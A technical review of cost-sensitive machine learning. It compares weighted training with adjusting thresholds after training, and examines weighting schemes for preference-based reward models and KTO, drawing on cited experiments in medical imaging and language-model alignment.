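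## Weighting during training compared with adjusting afterwards

Weighted training and ex post adjustment lead to the same decisions if the model learns everything it can from the data. Real models learn less than that, so one method may perform worse than the other. Elkan conjectured in 2001 that adding costs to training might make little difference compared with applying them to the decision. In 2022 Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded from an empirical comparison of cost-sensitive strategies that including the costs at some stage matters more than which stage is chosen. Autor, Caplin and colleagues cite both views in *Misaligned by Design* (2025) and report that, in their experiments, weighted training did worse than ex post adjustment even on the weighted loss that it minimizes.

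### The X-ray and image experiments

The main experiment used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one of fourteen conditions or "no finding". The researchers trained a 121-layer network on 70% of them and tested it on 20%. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In most of the experiments, one class counted 99 times as much as each of the others. For the X-rays, this was one of four lung or heart conditions, each of which made up between 0.3% and 10.5% of the training data. For the photographs, it was the class the model found hardest, because the model was already close to perfect on the rest. Another X-ray experiment weighted every class by its rarity.

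Autor and colleagues trained one model on the weighted loss and another on the ordinary log loss. They then converted the second model's probabilities into those a weighted model should output, and scored both models on the weighted loss. They scaled the weights so that always predicting the base rates would give the same loss under either method, because otherwise one method might have scored better only by taking larger steps during training. A second measure, classification utility, gives each correct label the weight of its class, so it depends only on the final decisions. The table shows averages over five training runs.

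| Favoured class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post adjustment | Reduction in loss | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (fluid or other matter in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
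| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

For pneumonia, ex post adjustment was ahead after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and its worst run had a loss of 0.755, lower than the 0.796 of the best weighted run. The two methods' ranges overlapped only for infiltration. The decisions changed much less than the probabilities did. A hospital that looked only at the final label would have gained nothing for an enlarged heart or an infiltration, and for cats, a 27% drop in loss came with an improvement of only 0.001 in utility.

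The pneumonia results also rest on only about 55 cases, or 0.3% of roughly 18,000 test images. The five runs show how much the results vary by chance in training, but they give little information about how much the results depend on which 55 patients were in the test set. The researchers reported each run at its best point on the test data, which makes both methods look better than they are. They also kept standard training settings, so a learning rate tuned for the weighted loss might narrow the gap.

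Developers still have to account for costs, because ordinary training has an advantage only if someone adjusts the model's predictions afterwards. When Autor and colleagues left the ordinary model's pneumonia predictions unadjusted, weighted training clearly did better on both measures.

The gap may also be small for simple decisions. Three of the four researchers had earlier trained models to answer only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, and found a statistically significant effect that was too small to matter much in practice. They take this to suggest that the damage grows with task complexity. A triage tool that only chooses between telling a patient to wait and sending them to hospital is closer to that earlier experiment than to the one with fifteen labels.

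### How weights can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that a classifier performs under a single loss, learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to report given what it has learned. Cost weights lead the classifier to choose correctly what to report, but their effect on learning depends on how far the loss falls when the model learns a new distinction.

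Suppose a group of patients has an average risk of 50%, and the model could learn a pattern that splits them into equal halves at 30% and 70%. Under ordinary log loss, learning the pattern lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.611, a gain of 0.082. Now suppose positive cases have a weight of 1.98 and negative cases 0.02, a ratio of 99 to 1 with an average of 1. The best report is 99% for the undivided group, and 97.7% and 99.6% for the two halves. Learning the pattern then lowers the loss from 0.0560 to 0.0527, a gain only about a twenty-fifth as large, because the heavy weight already pushes every report close to certainty and the pattern barely changes them. In the extreme case, where one class has all the weight, the best report is always that class, and learning the pattern doesn't lower the loss at all.

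Multiplying both weights by 25 would, in theory, restore the size of the gain. Autor and colleagues reply that developers would then have to lower the learning rate to keep training stable, which would cancel the change.

This explanation is incomplete, because a hospital with a threshold of 1% makes the same decision for patients at 30% and at 70% and doesn't need to tell them apart. It needs to separate patients at 0.5% from patients at 2%, and near zero a weighted loss can offer a larger gain than an ordinary one. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that weighting might therefore help where early learning is very easy. The flattening does harm at 99 to 1 only if the coarse distinctions help the model learn the fine ones. That is plausible for a deep network, which may recognize a faint pneumonia with the same features it learned from obvious ones. The experiments measured the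 final result, not this intermediate step.

Autor and colleagues also considered a statistical explanation. In ordinary regression, if every observation is equally noisy, unweighted estimates are more precise than weighted ones. They rejected this explanation because, if it were right, unweighted training would do better even without adjustment, and it did worse. Their objection rules out the simplest version, but weights could still add noise to what the model learns while shifting its reports in a useful direction. Adjusting afterwards would then give the useful shift without the noise. Weighting cats 99 to 1 makes the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 about as informative as 5,900, by the formula for effective sample size given earlier.

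Both explanations support the same advice. But if noise causes the gap, more pneumonia cases should help weighted training catch up, whereas if the flattened loss causes it, more cases alone might not be enough.

### A general argument for adjusting afterwards

Autor and colleagues tested one set of weights at a time. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks when ordinary training is better regardless of the costs of errors. His theory describes a trained model by the risks it assigns across a population. If the model is calibrated, these risks average to the base rate, so a more informative model spreads them further apart.

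Suppose half of all patients have a 10% risk of a disease and half have a 40% risk. Missing a case costs 7 and treating a healthy person costs 3, which gives a treatment threshold of 30%. With a model that can distinguish the two groups, the hospital treats only the second group. Per 100 patients, the cost is 5 × 7 for the missed cases plus 30 × 3 for the needless treatments, or 125. Now suppose weighted training produces a model whose calibrated risks are only 21% and 29%. Both are below the threshold, so the hospital treats no one, and the 25 missed cases cost 175. Moving the threshold can't recover the loss, because the model doesn't separate the patients well enough.

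Gans proves that if weighted training squeezes the risks together in this way, it cannot benefit any user who makes the best decision from those risks, including the user whose costs set the weights. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that serves many hospitals or whose error costs may change.

The theorem depends on whether weights really do squeeze the risks together, and for weighted log loss that isn't guaranteed. Gans derives the factor by which weights change the gain from a little more information about patients at risk q:

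ρ(q) = w₀w₁ / [(1 − q)w₀ + q w₁]

Here w₁ is the weight on emergencies and w₀ the weight on everyone else. The theorem requires the factor to be at most 1 at every level of risk, so neither weight can be above 1. Weights of 1 and 1/99 meet this condition. Weights of 99 and 1 have the same ratio but don't meet it, because they make the factor at least 1 at every level of risk. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, the factor is about 1/25 at a risk of 50%, exactly 1 at the 1% threshold and about 1.8 at a risk of 0.1%.

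The overall scale of the weights therefore matters to the proof even though it doesn't affect which report is best. Gans acknowledges that developers must check the condition for common choices of weights. He also assumes that one model's risks are a narrower version of the other's. A weighted model that became better at sorting low-risk patients and worse at sorting high-risk ones would break that assumption, and the last pair of weights makes such a model more likely.

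Developers can test Gans's theory on their own models. They first calibrate the ordinary model and the one trained with weighting. For each model, they then calculate how far predicted risk exceeds each possible cut-off on average, counting patients below the cut-off as zero, and plot the averages as a curve. If the ordinary model's curve is higher throughout, its predicted risks are more spread out, as the theory predicts. If the curves cross, the theory doesn't fit that case.

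### Weights that fade during training

Weighted training can also fail because the weights stop having any effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to that number. Models with different weights agreed on an average test image 82% of the time, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which tends to raise agreement, but it still suggests that the weights had little effect.

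The reason is that these networks can classify every training image correctly. A model that has to make some errors can use the weights to decide which ones, but a model that makes no errors on its training data has no such choice. It can still lower the log loss by making its scores larger. For a correctly classified example whose score is m points on the right side of the boundary, the loss is close to e^(−m). A weight of 99 changes this to

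99 e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 4.6))

so the weight acts like a fixed handicap of 4.6 points. That is a lot when scores are around 5 and almost nothing when they are around 500.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear model moves towards the boundary with the widest margin between them, whatever the weights. Weights affect only how quickly it gets there, and larger weights on the examples nearest the boundary speed it up. Progress is very slow, because the distance from the final boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so weights can matter for a long time in practice. If the classes overlap, the weights do change the final boundary. For neural networks that fit all their training data, Xu and colleagues show that weights don't change the final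 margin when there is almost no regularization.

Stopping training early preserves some of the effect of weighting. So does L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, because it prevents the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the scores and didn't restore the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. With early stopping or L2 regularization, the cost ratio in the model's behaviour depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty. A hospital that assigned a ratio of 99 to 1 could end up with 40 to 1 or 3 to 1, and it couldn't detect the change from the loss.

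Changing the mix of training examples worked better than weighting the loss. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training data, the networks favoured the more common animal, and weights in the loss failed to correct the imbalance. A developer with plenty of data may therefore get a more lasting effect from Elkan's resampling than from weights, although the two are equivalent in theory.

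Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, agree that the weights lose their effect but attribute this to the exponential tail of the log loss, not the size of the networks. If the loss on a correctly classified example instead falls in inverse proportion to its score, multiplying every score by ten divides every loss by ten, so the more heavily weighted examples keep their share of the total. With this kind of loss, weights kept their effect in networks that classified all their training data correctly, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the weighted log loss. The tests used a set of cat and dog images with ten cats for every dog, and a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour and sex were correlated. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and on the photographs it removed most of the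 difference between them.

The remedy makes costs harder to assign. In the linear setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, the best weight for a rare class is the cube of the imbalance ratio, rather than the ratio itself. With ten cats per dog, dogs would need a weight of about 1,000. In the network experiments, they raised the weights to powers of 1.5 and 2, the largest that kept training stable. They were correcting for imbalance, but the lesson applies to error costs too. Under such a loss, developers have to tune the weight and can no longer copy it from a cost matrix.

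A small replication supports the original observation. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, used the same network design on images of cats and dogs, with weights up to 128 to 1 and three random seeds. The differently weighted models converged by about epoch 230. L2 regularization restored part of the effect of weighting on balanced data but not on imbalanced data. Because the images and network were nearly the same as before, the replication doesn't show how far the finding extends.

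The X-ray results are consistent with the effect of weights fading during training. Autor and colleagues found their best models within the first ten epochs, when weights can still have a strong effect. Their weighted models behaved differently from unadjusted ones but learned less. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the weights ended up having almost no effect.

Undoing weights by formula is risky because their effect can fade during training. If a weight of 99 no longer affects a network's output, a reported 50% means 50%, and dividing the odds by 99 wrongly turns it into 1%. Adjusting afterwards also works poorly with such networks. Multiplying the odds by 99 adds 4.6 to each log-odds score, which changes few decisions when the scores run into the hundreds. Developers would first have to recalibrate the network on cases left out of its training.

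### When costs belong in training

The case for weighted training is clearest for small models. Dmochowski and colleagues' straight-line example showed that such models have to make some errors, and that moving the threshold afterwards can't change the slope of the line. Vo trained two models with weights to separate two interlocking crescents of points. After 10,000 epochs, a logistic regression's boundary still favoured the more heavily weighted class, while a small neural network separated the crescents whatever the weights. A short scorecard that doctors can read, which some hospitals insist on, is limited in the same way as the logistic regression, so the weights would still affect it.

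Including error costs in training may also make sense when the decision is more complicated than applying a threshold. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) considers problems such as choosing a route from predicted travel times on many roads. A decision-focused loss ignores errors on roads that no sensible route uses, so a model that can't predict every road accurately can be trained to be accurate on the roads that affect the choice. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2019) notes that minimizing this loss directly may be intractable even for linear models, so developers have to use an approximation. The X-ray results are another reason for caution, because training on a loss closer to the final goal can give worse results. But those experiments used one fixed weight per class, so they don't show how a loss based on whole decisions would perform.

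Weighted training is also the better choice if nobody will adjust the output later. Some systems return only a label, and some users apply the default cut-off of 0.5 even when the manual recommends a different one. In these cases, weighted training should be compared with unadjusted predictions, and it did better than they did in the X-ray experiment.

People may use good probabilities badly. Gans cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received AI risk scores and were told that the scores were well calibrated. Many overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. Gans models this by assuming that more informative output takes more attention, which reduces its value to the user. Suppose an ordinary model is worth 10 to a doctor before counting attention and takes 8 units of it, while a weighted model is worth 8 and takes 4. If each unit of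 attention subtracts 0.25, the ordinary model is better, by 8 to 7. At 0.75, the weighted model is better, by 5 to 4. The two are equal at 0.5, which is the value lost (2) divided by the attention saved (4).

This argument works only if the model's output can't be changed before the doctor sees it. If a developer trains an ordinary model and shows its risks as two or three categories, with boundaries set by the error costs, the doctor needs less attention to read the output and the hospital keeps the detailed probabilities. Gans makes this point himself. So if probabilities are hard to read, that is often a reason to change the display before changing the loss.

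### From classifiers to language models

The results apply most directly to the separate models that many language-model products use to estimate whether an answer is acceptable before the user sees it. Gans argues that developers should train such a model with an ordinary proper scoring rule and put the costs into the rule that decides whether to show the answer, refuse, try again or call a human. If the company later decides that a harmful answer is worse than it had thought, it only has to change a threshold. The X-ray results support this advice, though with just two classes, acceptable or not, the gain in accuracy could be as small as in the earlier pneumonia experiment. In that case, being able to change the costs later would be the better reason to follow the advice.

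Ex post adjustment is harder to apply to the model that writes the answers. Autor and colleagues limit their analysis to classification and leave out sequential settings, but an answer is a sequence that may be hundreds of tokens long. A language model computes probabilities for the next token. None of these is the probability that the whole answer contains a fatal dose, which a hospital would need in order to apply its cost ratio. That probability has to come from another source, such as a separate classifier or the model's own stated confidence, and that source needs its own training.

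Another way to adjust after training is to state the costs of errors in the prompt. This leaves the trained model unchanged, but it works only as well as the model follows the instruction. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested varied widely in how well they did so. Setting a threshold outside the model avoids this problem.

For reinforcement learning from human feedback, Gans uses a standard result. If training maximizes a score while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

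old probability × e^(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the score measures what users want and their wants stay fixed, this raises the average quality of the answers. The drawback appears when the priorities change. Say a model is equally likely to give a cautious answer or a detailed one, and the training score favours the cautious answer by 0.5. With β = 0.1, the odds become e^5 to 1, or about 148 to 1. If a doctor later needs the detailed answer, eight samples from the original model would include at least one 99.6% of the time. Eight samples from the trained model would include one about 5% of the time.

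Gans concludes that developers whose goals vary should keep a flexible model and select among its answers, as long as they have the resources to generate several. His proof compares the trained model with a selector that always picks the best available answer. A real selector makes mistakes and takes computing time, so it may still be better to use training to account for errors that are serious for every user, such as a tenfold overdose.

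The effect of weighting is less likely to fade during ordinary fine-tuning. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, or passes through the data, but the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. A weighted loss should therefore still affect a language model after a few epochs, though perhaps not at the ratio the developer assigned. Developers would have to infer the actual ratio from the finished model's decisions on new cases, as Yamin and colleagues did for triage.

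## Weighting human comparisons and ratings

Raters who compare two answers can report both which is better and by how much. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open language models, raters chose among four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or "unsure". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and allowed no ties. The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores these levels, but newer losses use them. A strong preference doesn't necessarily mean that the rejected answer was a serious mistake, because raters also strongly prefer neat answers to messy ones.

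### Losses that use the strength of a preference

Let Δ be the score gap, meaning the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let m be the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The plain loss is −log σ(Δ). The loss in *Llama 2* subtracts a margin from the gap:

−log σ(Δ − m)

The chosen answer now has to lead by m points before the loss falls to 0.69, its level at a tie under the plain loss. Wang and colleagues multiply the loss instead, which they call scaled Bradley-Terry:

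−m log σ(Δ)

A "much better" pair then counts as if it appeared three times in the data. The table gives the losses Wang and colleagues calculated for four cases.

| Score gap Δ | Strength m | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the reward model ranks the answers correctly but with a gap of only 1, although the rater chose "much better". Wang and colleagues worry that a margin loss as high as 2.13 could move the model away from a correct prediction. This seems unlikely for the pair itself, because all three losses push the gap upwards, with a slope of 0.27 for the plain loss, 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss. The margin and scaled losses therefore have almost the same effect here, but they differ more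 when the gap is large in either direction. At a gap of 3, the margin loss has a slope of 0.50 and the scaled loss 0.14, so the margin loss keeps widening gaps that are already right. At a gap of −3, the slopes are 1.00 and 2.86, so the scaled loss has most of its effect on serious misrankings.

Developers have to choose the margins or weights by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that these choices don't follow from any model of how people use a rating scale. They make the same objection to soft labels, which treat a "much better" rating as, say, a 95% vote for the winner and a 5% vote for the loser. Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The reward model learns thresholds ζ that divide the possible score gaps into ranges, one for each rating. For a rating of strength k in favour of an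 answer that leads by Δ,

P(rating k) = σ(ζ_(k+1) − Δ) − σ(ζ_k − Δ)

and the loss is −log P. The threshold above the top rating is infinite, and ratings in favour of the other answer work the same way in reverse.

Suppose the model has learned thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. At a gap of 1, a "much better" rating has a probability of σ(1 − 2.5), or 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. For this top rating, the formula is the margin loss with a learned margin of 2.5. For weaker ratings, the gap can also be too wide. If the rater chose "slightly better" and the gap is 5, the loss is 4.0, because such a large gap should have led to a stronger rating. By contrast, a wider gap in the right direction always lowers the plain, margin and scaled losses. The thresholds need a penalty on their size. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, without one, a model that predicts every rating correctly could keep lowering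 its loss by enlarging all its scores and thresholds together.

### Measured gains

*Llama 2* reports that the margin made Meta's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. Wang and colleagues compared the losses on a 70-billion-parameter model, using the same comparisons for each. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 answer pairs, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss scored 92.7. In the safety category, however, the margin loss scored highest at 94.6, followed by the scaled loss at 93.2 and the plain loss at 90.5. For each loss, the researchers reported the saved version of the model that scored highest on RewardBench itself, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

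The differences almost disappeared when the same researchers trained a language model directly on the comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about three points either way.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The best version of their ordinal loss had the highest average score in seven of them. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in seven of the 12 and lost to it in five, so the advantage Wang and colleagues found doesn't seem to be general.

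In one of these settings, the ordinal loss also reduced the number of misranked pairs from 433 under the plain loss to 282. The average gap by which the wrong answer outscored the right one fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. This gap is measured on each model's own score scale, so dividing all of a model's scores by ten would reduce it by 90% without correcting any errors. The gap can also be small when the answer wrongly ranked first is a fatal one.

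The researchers also tried a form of ex post adjustment, fitting the rating thresholds to reward models that they had already trained. The best of these predicted the exact rating for 16.1% of test pairs, compared with 29.7% when the model learned scores and thresholds together. This experiment tested something different from the X-ray experiment, so the results are not directly comparable, though they appear opposite. Here, the already-trained models had all used margin, scaled or soft-label losses, so none was an unweighted baseline, and the goal was to predict ratings rather than to reduce the cost of decisions.

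### What a weight does to the ideal score gap

Suppose that a share q of raters prefers answer A to answer B. Let the loss have a weight of w₁ when A wins and w₂ when B wins, and let Δ be the score of A minus the score of B. As in a weighted classifier, the ratio of the weights multiplies the odds that the model learns, here the odds that A wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model the score gap is the logarithm of those odds, so the ideal gap is

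Δ = log[q/(1 − q)] + log(w₁/w₂)

If the weight depends only on the pair, w₁ equals w₂ and the last term is zero. For the tenfold overdose that only 60% of raters voted against, giving the pair a weight of 99 leaves its ideal gap at 0.4, still far below the 4.6 for the spelling mistake. If the weight of 99 applies only to votes for the safe answer, the gap rises by log 99 to 5.0. But to assign such a weight, developers have to know which answer is dangerous, and they can't learn that from a comparison alone.

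Weights on whole pairs matter when the model can't achieve every ideal gap. Suppose the votes imply a gap of 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 4 between A and C. No three scores can produce all of these gaps, because the first two add up to 2. The weights then determine which gaps the model gets closest to.

Even a margin that depends only on the pair changes the ideal gap. If raters split 60 to 40 and all rated their choice "much better", a margin of 3 on every vote raises the ideal gap from 0.4 to 2.3, which implies far more agreement than there was.

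The scaled loss can also shift the gap if each rater's vote enters training separately. For example, 40% of raters might notice an overdose and call the safe answer "much better", while 60% miss it and call the dangerous answer "slightly better" because it is tidier. The plain loss puts the dangerous answer ahead by 0.4. If "much better" votes have a weight of 3 and "slightly better" votes a weight of 1, the safe answer leads by log[(0.4 × 3)/(0.6 × 1)], or 0.7.

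Wang and colleagues combined the votes before training, which can have the opposite effect. They collected three to five ratings for most pairs, kept the three most similar and averaged them. If two raters out of five spotted the overdose, the ratings from the three who missed it would be the most similar, and the dangerous answer would enter the training data as the winner. They also dropped pairs whose three most similar ratings were still far apart. Leaving out both steps lowered their RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.3, so the cleaning helped by that measure. But RewardBench doesn't weight misrankings by harm, so the score could hardly show whether the cleaning had removed a few warnings about serious errors.

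### Strength, confidence and cost

Strength of preference is how much better one answer seems to a rater. Confidence is how likely the rater is to be right, and error cost is the harm that follows if the model learns the wrong lesson. A rater can be certain that a well-laid-out recipe is much better than a jumbled one, even though confusing the two would hurt nobody. A pharmacist may see only a 30% chance that a dose is wrong, but the possible harm is large. The expected cost is that 30% multiplied by the harm, and a strength rating provides neither number.

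Rating scales often merge these quantities. In *Llama 2*, raters used the lowest level both when the difference was negligible and when they were unsure. Wang and colleagues told raters to choose "much better" if only one answer was correct, but also if the answers differed greatly in readability and formatting. The strongest preference counts three times as much as the weakest, whatever the reason for the rating. Their dataset excludes unsafe content, so raters had little chance to judge serious harm.

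Some methods set the margin from the model's confidence instead of from human ratings of preference strength. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this to train reward models for role-playing chatbots. The margin is large when the model finds the chosen answer much easier to predict, word by word, than the rejected one. They report a 13% improvement over the plain loss in ranking role-play answers. This method saves the expense of collecting strength ratings and may suit questions of style. It could be a poor guide for medical answers, because a rejected answer that recommends an overdose in fluent clinical prose is easy to predict, so the pair would get a small or even negative margin.

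*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to give a probability for every possible rating. The probabilities distinguish an answer that is certain to be rated 5 out of 10 from one that is equally likely to be rated 1 or 9, though both average 5. A hospital could accept the first answer and send the second to a pharmacist. Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks rose by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier models. The probabilities may still be poorly calibrated, because the model is trained to rate the chosen answer above the rejected one as often as possible, which pushes ratings towards the ends of the scale.

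### How weights amplify wrong labels

Wang and colleagues argue that weighting comparisons by strength of preference makes training more robust, because raters make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better. They didn't test this separately, but the accuracy figures in *Llama 2* fit the argument. Meta's safety reward model matched the raters' choices on 94.3% of "significantly better" safety pairs, but on only 55.3% of pairs in the lowest category. If 28 of 80 slight preferences and 1 of 20 strong ones are wrong, 29% of the unweighted training signal is wrong. Giving slight preferences a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3 lowers that share to (28 + 3)/140, or 22%.

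Weighting comparisons by harm can amplify labeling mistakes, because serious errors are often the hardest to spot. Suppose 8 of 80 ordinary comparisons are labeled wrong, and so are 8 of 20 comparisons that involve a dangerous dose. Without weights, 16% of the labels are wrong. If the dangerous pairs have a weight of 99 and the ordinary pairs a weight of 1, wrong labels make up (8 + 8 × 99)/(80 + 20 × 99), or 39%, of the total weight. The weights also reduce the effective sample size from 100 comparisons to about 22. A second expert opinion on those 20 pairs would probably help more than a larger weight.

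Weights that depend on the winner are even more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose 98% of raters prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, and each vote for the refusal has a weight of 99 because it might signal danger. The odds in favour of the helpful answer become 0.98/(0.02 × 99), or about 0.5, so the refusal gets the higher score. That is the right outcome if the 2% saw a real danger that the others missed, but if they pressed the wrong button, the model learns to refuse a harmless request.

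The learned thresholds of ordinal regression can correct for some rating habits. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. Replacing 25% of the labels at random did no measurable damage. These tests spread the labeling mistakes over the whole dataset, but harm weights are most vulnerable to mistakes concentrated in the pairs where a model's error would do the most harm.

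### KTO's weights for good and bad outputs

Some feedback comes as a verdict on a single answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, trains a language model directly on such verdicts. It uses separate weights for desirable outputs (λ_D) and undesirable ones (λ_U). The losses are

desirable: λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

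undesirable: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the current model to its probability under the original one. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the current model has moved from the original overall, and β determines how quickly the loss levels off. Training makes desirable outputs more likely relative to the reference point, and undesirable ones less likely.

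If people disagree about an output, the weights act as a cost ratio. Let u be the share of verdicts that call it undesirable. With z₀ held fixed, adding up the two losses shows that training pushes the output's probability down when λ_U u is greater than λ_D (1 − u), which means when

u > λ_D/(λ_D + λ_U)

This is the same decision threshold as before. With weights of 99 for undesirable outputs and 1 for desirable ones, KTO would discourage any output that more than 1% of people marked as bad. KTO could therefore use a cost matrix for good and bad outputs directly.

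KTO takes its name and the shape of its loss function from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make choices under uncertainty. In their experiments with money, the median person gave losses 2.25 times the weight of equal gains. That ratio would give a threshold of 31%, but it describes how people feel about losing money, not how much harm a wrong dose does. KTO instead sets both weights to 1 by default, which gives a threshold of 50%.

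When the data are unbalanced, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting desirable and undesirable examples by λ_D and λ_U so that λ_D n_D is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U n_U, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of each. For 1,000 good answers and 100 bad ones, with λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between 6.7 and 10. If there are only 50 bad answers, the range becomes 13.3 to 20, even though each bad answer is as harmful as before. The rule makes sense when developers have thrown away part of the data. In one experiment, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples, raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate and still did better than DPO. If the imbalance is real, however, the rule sets the cost ratio from the example counts, without anyone deciding how harmful each kind of error is.

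Ethayarajh and colleagues found the recommended range by experiment and suggest that it works because most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they penalize bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, raising λ_D from 1 to 2 while λ_U stayed at 1 lowered the score from 53.5 to 43.0, and cutting λ_D to 0.5 lowered it to 47.0. They say that for tasks such as preventing toxic language, it may be better to give undesirable outputs the larger total weight.

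A large λ_U may also have less effect than its size suggests. KTO's loss levels off at both ends, so examples that the model gets badly wrong hardly influence training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled data, but note that it can also make the model ignore hard but correctly labelled examples. If training has made a dangerous output so likely that β(r − z₀) is 5, the loss's slope is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 for an output at the reference point. Weighting the dangerous output by 99 raises its slope only to about 0.66.

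### When a reward-model error does no damage

A misranking that ruins one training run may make no difference to another. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the damage depends on the policy, which is the language model that developers train with the reward model's scores. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each answer has a logit, the number from which the policy computes the answer's probability. It changes at the rate

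π(y) × [r(y) − V]

where π(y) is the current probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward. An answer with a below-average reward generally becomes less likely, so getting the order of two such answers wrong usually does little damage. Nor does a wrong reward for an answer that the policy almost never gives, because π(y) is close to zero. Errors do harm when they give a bad answer the highest reward, or a middling one that attracts the policy before it finds the best answer.

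Some reward model errors even speed up training. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best answer, 30% for the mediocre one and 69% for the rest, its average reward is −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.37, and the best answer's at 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014. The policy therefore moves toward the mediocre answer first and can get stuck there. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer earns more than the average, so the policy moves directly toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that share no features.

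Ordinary ranking accuracy counts a pair as correct if the chosen answer has the higher score. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version, which counts it as correct if

r(rejected) < max{r(chosen), V̄}

where V̄ is an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt. Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. The measure excuses this misranking for a policy that averages 0.5, because neither answer would attract it, but counts it as an error for a policy that averages 0.1. The same reward model can therefore have a different accuracy for each policy.

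To test the measure, the researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would lead to the largest improvement. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help. Developers choosing a reward model still need to try it in training.

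Shang and colleagues also tested whether partly correct answers should earn partial credit. They asked a model to follow two formatting instructions at once, and compared giving half a point for each instruction followed with giving one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked.

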